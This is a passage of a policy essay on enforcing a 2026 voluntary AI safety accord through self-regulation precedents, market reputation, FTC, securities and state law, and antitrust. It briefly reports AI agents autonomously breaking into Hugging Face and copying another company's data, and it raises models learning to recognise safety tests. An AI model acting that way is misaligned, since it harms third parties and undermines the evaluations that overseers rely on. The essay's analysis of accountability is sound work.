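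The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. His title refers to the utilities' main motive, which was that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. King and Lenox, who discuss his account, stress that the nuclear industry differed greatly from the chemical industry. It had fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition among them, so a utility could spend money on safety without losing customers to a careless rival. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also backed the institute as what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

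According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice given the commission its own assessment of a plant. The commission could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

It is hard to tell how much of INPO's success depended on that power. Every nuclear utility belonged to the institute, so researchers have no outsiders to compare, and the commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Two referrals in about 20 years could mean that peer pressure solved most problems by itself, or that utilities took the threat of the commission so seriously that it rarely had to be carried out.

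The commission already existed in 1979 and had not prevented the accident, so INPO's peer inspections probably added something that federal inspectors could not supply alone. Responsible Care held meetings at which chemical executives could press laggards to improve, but no regulator was prepared to enforce its codes, and it achieved little. INPO most likely needed both the inspections and the commission.

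The table compares the four programs.

| Program | Who checked the members | What a failing member risked | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The members themselves | Expulsion, which never happened | None, and possibly a harmful one |
| 33/50 | Anyone, using emissions data required by law | Bad publicity | Mixed, with some signs of a real reduction |
| Climate Challenge | The Energy Department, using companies' own reports | Bad publicity | None overall, but early joiners did better |
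| INPO | Inspectors from an industry body | Disgrace among peers, or a shutdown by the regulator | Favorable, but with no comparison group |

King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programs rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that they need clear and impartial evaluation. The table fits his argument, although four programs with different goals are too few to prove it.

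The 2026 accord adds an outside check that Responsible Care at first lacked, but it has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. To copy INPO, the six companies would have to show one another their auditors' findings and report the worst findings to an agency that could halt a release, which CAISSI cannot do. The companies also compete far harder than regulated utilities did, so each has more to gain by skimping on safety.

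### What share prices reveal about reputation

Pollution studies test whether voluntary programs change conduct. Financial economists have tried to measure the reputational penalty, using the share prices of companies caught doing wrong. They take a company's loss of value relative to the market and subtract the fines, damages and other legal costs that investors could expect. They treat the remainder as the cost of lost trust.

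*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) applied this method to 585 companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission pursued between 1978 and 2002 for misstating their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the estimated reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the total legal penalties. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and about $3.08 more when the misstatement was revealed. Expected legal penalties explained 36 cents of the extra loss, and lost reputation explained $2.71.

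The researchers count any loss they don't subtract as reputational, including losses that occur because a scandal also reveals that a company's products sell badly or its managers are incompetent. The sample also contains only companies that the regulator caught, which may have been the worst offenders. Even if half of the $2.71 had other causes, lost trust would still have cost these companies more than legal penalties did.

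*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found a very different result for publicly traded companies accused of breaking environmental rules. Their share prices fell, but by roughly as much as the legal penalties would cost them. If a company loses $50 million in value and expects to pay $50 million in fines and cleanup costs, none of the loss reflects damage to its reputation. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that most of the punishment comes from the law, not the market.

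The difference fits the idea that markets mainly punish harm to people who do business with the company. Investors who have read false accounts will doubt the next ones, and will want a lower share price or a higher interest rate for the risk. But a customer who buys paint from a factory that pollutes a river gets the same paint as before. False accounts and pollution differ in other ways, though, so two separate studies are a weak test of the idea.

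Armour, Mayer and Polo made a closer comparison in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017) by looking at different kinds of victims within one country and one area of law. They examined companies that British authorities had penalized for breaking financial rules. Reputational losses were nearly nine times as large as the fines when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, but they found no such loss when it had hurt third parties.

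Customers can take their business elsewhere if an AI company loses their data or its agent deletes their files. But many AI safety promises mainly protect people who aren't customers. Going by these studies, a large market penalty for an incident like the Hugging Face breach would be surprising.

Bhopal is a partial exception. Its victims were outsiders, yet the disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation and pushed companies into a joint program. The pressure came largely from public opinion and the fear of new laws, and only after thousands of people had died.

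### Applying the findings to AI

The AI industry has too few companies for most of these methods. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 firms, whereas the obvious comparison for the 2026 accord is between six signatories and two companies that stayed out, Microsoft and Amazon. If those two later had the worst safety records of the eight, self-selection could still explain it, and chance alone would produce that result one time in 28. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join a program at the same time, which makes its effect hard to isolate.

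Having few members makes the program harder to study but may help it work. Six chief executives can watch one another more easily than 160 can, and each knows that a scandal at one company may bring regulation for all. In this respect, the accord is more like INPO than like Responsible Care.

AI also changes faster than chemical production. The EPA could track the same 17 substances from 1988 to 1995, and McGuire and colleagues followed plants for 18 years after 33/50 ended. An AI developer may replace its main model several times a year, and a test that was hard for a chatbot in 2023 reveals little about an agent that can operate a computer. Recorded incidents could fall because models had become safer, because they had learned to recognize tests, or because customers were using them for different work.

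Share prices will help only a little in measuring reputational losses, even for publicly traded companies. Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon are so large that the cost of a safety scandal could be hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements. If a company is worth $3 trillion and its shares often move by 1.5% in a day, its value regularly changes by $45 billion for reasons unrelated to safety, so a reputational loss of $5 billion would be nearly undetectable. Anthropic would be easier to study once its shares trade, since AI is its whole business.

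The biggest obstacle to testing the AI commitments is the lack of compulsory data. Researchers could test Responsible Care and 33/50 because a law made members and non-members report the same chemicals. Voluntary figures are a poor substitute. Vidovic and Khanna cite work by Kim and Lyon showing that companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas reductions were biased in the companies' favor, and AI companies' own incident reports are open to the same bias. If every frontier developer had to report incidents under common definitions, whether or not it had signed a commitment, researchers could at least see whether signatories' records improved faster than other companies'.

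## When a voluntary promise has legal consequences

The studies of share prices suggest that the law does more than the market to punish companies for harming people who are not their customers. Breaking a voluntary commitment is not an offense in itself. A claim for breach of contract would also be difficult, because the government gave the companies nothing definite in return for signing. But customers and investors hear these promises too, and other laws apply if a company misleads them.

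### When a broken promise counts as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. When the first seven companies signed voluntary commitments in 2023, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that breaking them could expose a company to liability under Section 5, because the FTC had already treated some broken public promises as deceptive. Zweifel-Keegan takes the same view of the 2026 accord in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*.

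Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a deception claim has three elements:

1. The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what the consumer bought or did.

The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone lost money.

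Facebook, now Meta, shows how a voluntary promise can become a legal duty. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of breaking promises about its users' privacy. Facebook settled without paying a fine but accepted an order that governed its later conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement under Section 5. An AI company that broke a promise for the first time would therefore probably face legal fees, bad publicity and years under an order, with large fines only if it then broke the order.

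### Testing the promise to hire an auditor

Under the accord's third layer, companies should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their controls. This layer makes a good test because it is fairly easy to establish whether a company has hired someone. Suppose that by March 2027 one signatory has hired nobody.

The FTC's first problem would be the word "should", which by itself expresses only an opinion. The agency would have to rely on the closing line, in which the signatories write that their companies are "committed to doing this". A defense lawyer would answer that "committed" describes an intention. The December deadlines are firmer, since each company was to hire its auditor by December 31. But the White House published those dates, so a company could argue that the statement was not its own. The case would be much stronger if the company had repeated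 the date in its own press release.

A broken promise is also difficult to challenge because it was not necessarily false when the company made it. The FTC could try to prove that the company never planned to hire an auditor, but it would need internal documents. It could also show that the company let customers keep expecting the audit after dropping the plan.

The claim would be strong on materiality. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to buyers, and the signatories themselves tied the measures to trust. Free Press Journal quotes them as writing that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and "in a way that builds trust with customers". A company that wrote this could not easily argue that its customers didn't care whether the auditor existed.

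The strength of the claim depends heavily on what the company did and what else it told people.

| What the company did | Deception claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised an independent audit without having an auditor | Strong | The advertisement is false about the present |
| Hired no auditor and published nothing more | Uncertain | "Committed" suggests a promise, but "should" leaves room for argument |
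| Hired a friendly firm and showed it very little | Weak | The signatories never defined independence |
| Ran controls in good faith, but a model still hacked another company | Weak | The failure does not show that the company misled anyone about its controls |
| Held its first board committee meeting in March | Very weak | The company only aimed to meet by the end of January |

A company might also argue that a pledge signed at the White House is political speech, which the First Amendment protects much more strongly than advertising. Nike tried a similar defense when an activist sued over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's highest court ruled in 2002 that such statements could count as commercial speech, and Nike settled the next year. The ruling doesn't bind federal courts, and the same argument might succeed for an AI company.

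### The FTC investigates

Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that a spokesperson confirmed on September 30, 2026, that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential safety risks. Trump had left the agency out of his list of enforcers the day before.

On October 14 the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials are the most relevant to broken promises, since a deception case starts with what a company told people. Curi's source also said the FTC planned to make top executives testify. The agency confirmed only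 that it was looking into potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

The investigation began in the summer, before the accord existed, and there is no public sign that it concerns a broken commitment to the government. As of early December 2026, neither the FTC nor the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appears to have brought a case over such a commitment. The closest case is a suit that a group of state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands. It alleges that OpenAI violated consumer protection laws by misleading users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was. The suit concerns what OpenAI told its users, which is easier to connect to a purchase than a pledge made at the White House.

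Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also leads the White House task force with Jay Clayton (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). If a company misses one of the December deadlines, Ferguson could use FTC subpoenas to find out why, a power the accord gives no one. But he would also be admitting that a voluntary arrangement he helps to run had failed. The task force has more work to do with the companies, because it owes the president a report on AI's risks and the government's responsibilities in the first half of February 2027. For that work, it has asked a council of outside science advisers to examine "model control and accountability", among other subjects (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

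Ferguson has favored a narrow reading of the FTC's powers over AI. In 2024 he dissented when the agency penalized Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the FTC can call a practice unfair only if it proves a substantial injury that people could not avoid, and that customers' possible misuse of a general tool was not enough. As chair, he had the order against Rytr withdrawn. That record suggests he would be reluctant to bring an unfairness case over a risk that has not yet hurt anyone. His record is less of an obstacle to a deception case over a false statement about an audit, because the company itself made the statement.

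Section 5 can also push companies away from safety measures. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the FTC warned in a proposed policy statement that companies that "alter or steer" an AI model's answers to comply with certain state laws risk deceiving consumers. Section 5's effect on AI safety will depend a good deal on who runs the agency.

### Misleading investors

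To win a fraud suit under federal securities law, investors must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, and that they lost money as a result. When a company sells shares to the public for the first time, buyers can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving that the company intended it.

Suppose Anthropic told investors in its registration statement that an outside auditor had tested all of its safety controls, when the auditor had tested only half. If the shares fell once the truth came out, buyers would have a fairly simple claim. Their claim would be much weaker if Anthropic had written only that it was committed to safety, because courts usually consider such language too vague for an investor to rely on. Goldman Sachs spent more than a decade defending itself against shareholders over similar statements,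 such as that integrity was at the heart of its business. In 2023 an appeals court ruled that the shareholders could not sue as a class.

Warnings to investors can also mislead. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet for not updating its warnings about security risks after Google discovered a flaw that exposed users' data. An AI company would run the same legal risk if it warned investors that its agents might break into other systems when it knew they already had.

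The SEC's head of enforcement says the agency's lawyers are now watching for companies that do not properly disclose their use of AI, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. Law360's *AI Governance Tips For Avoiding Securities Suits* describes a shareholder suit against the lending platform Upstart over its statements about AI. Neither example is about a safety commitment, but the legal theory would be the same.

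Shareholders can also sue directors under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, if the directors made no real effort to monitor a serious risk or ignored clear warnings. The leading recent case involved Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose board had no system for overseeing food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. No final Delaware decision had yet applied this duty to failures of AI governance, according to Law360's *Operational AI Washing*. A board that sets up the committee described in the accord reduces the risk of a suit like Blue Bell's. But the committee's minutes will also show which warnings the directors received, which would help shareholders if the directors ignored them.

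### What California's law adds

Lawmakers can make a company's own promise binding, as California did in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, how it protects the weights of unreleased models and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer must then follow its framework. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

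The act fills several gaps in a deception claim. The attorney general does not have to show that any customer cared about the framework, and a company cannot escape liability by staying silent, because it must publish one. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company writes the accord's external audit into its California framework, skipping the audit could violate state law.

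But each developer still writes its own framework and can change it, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its pledge to pause training, though it could penalize a company that kept such a pledge on its website and ignored it. The penalty is also small for these companies. At its revenue rate from July to September 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

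SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but most of the categories require a death or injury, or evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that copies limited data from another company might not meet any of these definitions. The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations may be another gap, since a developer that learns to train powerful models with less computing power could stay below it. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) criticizes earlier rules for measuring computing power instead of risk.

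Beier and MacCarthy report that Illinois has enacted the first law requiring a yearly outside audit of large AI models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the law. California passed a law on audit standards in September 2026, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

The Trump administration wants to override many state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court (Greenberg Traurig, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework*, 2025). It also directed the FTC and other agencies to act against the laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court or Congress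 to agree. Congress was unwilling in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws.

### Suits over what the agents did

On September 28, 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a state court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, alleging that the company's safety measures were inadequate. The next day, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. Neither case had produced a ruling when Walker and Duball covered them on September 30.

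The San Francisco plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law and of "knowingly employing an unfair business practice". Neither claim requires them to prove that OpenAI broke a promise. One difficulty for them is that no person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Duball reports that the complaint cites the frontier AI act to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defense. Another California statute, AB 316, seems more useful to them because it bars companies from arguing in civil suits that an AI system caused the harm on its own.

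Federal hacking law has no such rule. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to someone who "intentionally" gains access to a computer. Law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to the acts of AI agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The same problem could arise in finance. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks what could replace proof of intent if an agent commits a financial crime with no person behind it.

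The accord could still matter in future negligence suits. Someone injured by an AI system generally has to show that its developer took less care than a reasonable company would. Courts accept common practice in an industry as evidence of reasonable care. Six leading companies have now signed a document listing what frontier developers should do, so a plaintiff could cite it against a developer that did none of those things, perhaps even one that never signed. In a negligence case, the word "should" helps the plaintiff because it describes a standard for all frontier developers.

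### What Congress has done

Senator Mark Warner proposed a firmer arrangement than the federal review, with access to AI models 45 days before release, compared with a maximum of 30 days under Order 14409. An objection stopped his bill. Because a single objection can prevent the Senate from passing a bill quickly, the outcome shows little about how many senators opposed it.

Congress has other proposals to work from. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require outside audits of frontier developers. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a blueprint OpenAI published in June 2026 would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Liu notes that as soon as Trump signed Order 14409, people called on Congress to make the review under it mandatory.

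According to Duball, Congress was still at an impasse at the end of September. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the technology had advanced beyond the proposals of an earlier House task force and that consensus was "elusive".

### The case against binding rules

Opponents of new AI laws argue that the existing ones are enough. David Sacks points out that companies already face punishment if they neglect security. Ferguson thinks Congress should consider new powers only after product liability and consumer protection law prove inadequate. Neither wants AI companies to escape responsibility. Ferguson rejects the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses its maker, since nobody blames a tool for doing what someone told it to do.

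They also distrust the companies that ask for regulation. Ferguson has accused leading AI companies of frightening Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep smaller competitors out. This argument has some merit, because complying with a rule can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. A $10 million audit would take 0.1% of annual revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% at one that earns $50 million.

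The last argument is that rules could slow progress. In his Rytr dissent, Ferguson credited America's commercial power partly to its "tolerant attitude toward innovation and new industry". On the day of the accord, Vice President JD Vance promoted working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Officials who think this way fear that a rule written for today's models would delay better ones and shrink America's lead over China.

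Lawmakers can answer the worry about small companies by exempting them, as California largely did with its revenue threshold. The argument from existing law is harder to accept for catastrophic risks because, as safety advocates reply to Sacks, those laws apply only after the damage is done. A lawsuit can compensate the victims of a data breach and make the next company more careful, but no company could pay for a disaster that killed a million people. Both sides have less evidence about innovation, since no country has required frontier developers to obtain a license for long enough to measure the effect.

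### Two voluntary frameworks that turned out differently

Governments can also make a voluntary standard binding without a new statute. Liu explains when this works, drawing on the Cybersecurity Framework and the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights.

A law passed in 2014 kept the federal standards laboratory's new Cybersecurity Framework voluntary. But federal agencies already had officials responsible for computer security and inspectors who audited it every year. In 2016 the government reorganized those audits around the framework's five main functions, so agencies were using its terms before anyone required them to. The next year Trump ordered agencies to adopt the framework and to report within 90 days how they were doing so. The White House budget office could flag or cut the technology budget of any agency that did badly.

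The framework then spread through federal contract rules to companies that sold to the government. Ohio, Utah and other states gave businesses another reason to adopt it by letting those that follow a recognized security standard use that as a defense in lawsuits over data breaches. The framework is still voluntary for most private operators of critical infrastructure.

Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights covered private companies across the economy. The government had no budget or contract it could use to influence how those companies treated their customers' data, so only Congress could have made the document binding.

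Liu thinks frontier AI is closer to the cybersecurity case, because the government buys a lot of AI. The government could, for example, buy AI models only from developers whose outside auditors report to a federal agency. This condition would need no new penalty, because a developer that refused it would lose the contract. Representative Ro Khanna already wants the auditors under the accord to report to a federal agency.

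But the federal government has already used its contracts to demand fewer safety limits, in its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A president can also cancel a purchasing rule as easily as his predecessor issued it. The state laws on data breaches may be a better model because they give companies a lasting reward for meeting a standard. The public would get too little in return, however, if each company wrote its own standard.

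### Liability and vaguer promises

A company that expects lawsuits over its promises has a reason to promise less. Suppose a precise promise, to have an auditor test every model before release, earns a company $30 million in goodwill, while a vague one, to arrange regular outside reviews, earns $20 million. The company means to keep the precise promise but thinks it has a 5% chance of breaking it by accident. If a breach would cost $40 million in court, the expected cost is $2 million, and the precise promise is still worth making. If a breach would cost $400 million, the expected cost is $20 million, and the vague promise is the better choice even for a company that intends to keep its word.

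The companies' texts are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. Lawyers may have put "should" into the accord and "will aim to" into the deadline for board committees, but the drafters may also have been in a hurry or unable to agree. Many of the 2023 commitments were also vague, when an FTC case over AI safety must have seemed unlikely.

Legal risk can also discourage companies from reporting their failures. Florida's attorney general supported his request by citing an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential incidents. A company that searches its records thoroughly gives its opponents more evidence to use against it. The risk may extend to outside evaluators, since Zweifel-Keegan writes that the FTC's investigation reportedly also covers METR. Companies may be less willing to share files with an evaluator that expects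 to hand its own to the government.

Lawmakers can limit both effects. If a statute specifies what a company must publish, the company cannot protect itself by publishing less. An exception for honest mistakes, like the one in California's act, reduces a company's liability for an accidental breach without protecting a company that lies. Voluntary commitments have neither feature, so liability is more likely to make them vaguer.

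### Joint promises and antitrust law

Companies that make promises together risk violating antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development.

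The claim looks difficult to prove from public statements alone. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2007, plaintiffs have needed more than evidence that competitors behaved similarly, and companies are generally free to lobby the government together for a new rule. But a private agreement to delay new models would be much riskier legally, because it would deprive customers of better products, just as an agreement among carmakers to stop improving their engines would.

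The accord is safer because it does not restrict what the companies may sell or when. Each company promises to monitor its own models and hire its own auditor, and courts often allow competitors to develop common safety standards. The regular meetings to discuss best practices carry more risk, especially if the companies discuss release dates. Trump's signature gives them little protection, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that encouragement from officials does not exempt competitors from antitrust law.

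Dario Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. FTC Chair Ferguson, whose agency also enforces antitrust law, doubts the sincerity of companies that seek both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The companies may not need a waiver for most of what they want to do. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than people in the debate suggest.

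The risk grows if the companies try to enforce their promises on one another. If one signatory refused to hire an auditor, for example, Nvidia and the others might agree to stop supplying it with chips and cloud computing. That would be a powerful penalty, but it would look like a group boycott, which courts have long treated with suspicion even when the aim was worthy. A government agency acting under a statute could impose a similar penalty without that problem.
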